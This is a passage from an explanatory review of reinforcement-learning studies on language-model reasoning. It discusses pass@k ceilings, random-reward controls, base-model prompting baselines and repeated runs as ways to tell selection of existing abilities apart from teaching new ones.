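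Wu and colleagues' clean arithmetic test is evidence for new abilities, because training with correct rewards took the model beyond what they considered the base model's ceiling. But on MATH-500 they had estimated this ceiling with pass@16, which allows only 16 attempts per problem, compared with hundreds in the other study. A model might exceed its pass@16 just by becoming reliable at problems it previously solved once in 50 attempts.

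The large gain at the end of OLMo-2's pretraining is ambiguous for the same reason. If a model solves every problem 2.5% of the time, 100 attempts at each will solve about 92% of them. Mao and colleagues did not measure pass@k but suggest it for future work.

Tasks that are almost impossible to solve by chance give clearer evidence. In an artificial task from Amani and colleagues, 256 random attempts would succeed only 0.4% of the time, but their model learned the task with the help of partial reference solutions. Training with rewards can therefore produce an ability the model almost entirely lacked, although the reference solutions supplied part of the information.

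Any model would eventually write any solution given enough attempts, so no exact number of attempts separates selecting solutions the base model can already write from teaching it new ones. In practice, a solution that the base model would write once in a billion attempts is new.

### The necessary control runs

A study needs several comparisons to tell the three claims apart:

| Result | Claim it supports | Example |
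|---|---|---|
| An uninformative reward works about as well as the real one | The reward is irrelevant | In-domain translation with a constant reward |
| The real reward works better, but the base model solves the same problems in many attempts | The reward selects | The mathematics and programming models of Yue and colleagues |
| The trained model solves problems that the base model still fails after many attempts | Training teaches | The artificial task of Amani and colleagues |

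The uninformative reward has to suit the algorithm. It can be constant for REINFORCE without a baseline, but it must be random for GRPO. A separate run that rewards only the required format shows how much of the gain comes from learning that format.

A fair comparison also requires prompting the base model well. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the Qwen experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the base model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4%, almost as much as training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format greatly lowered the base model's score and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

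Researchers should test more than one family of models, using problems written after the models' training data was collected. They should also repeat each run and fix the stopping point in advance. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, Mao and colleagues measured an average gain of 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80%, which on its own would have suggested that random rewards work very well.
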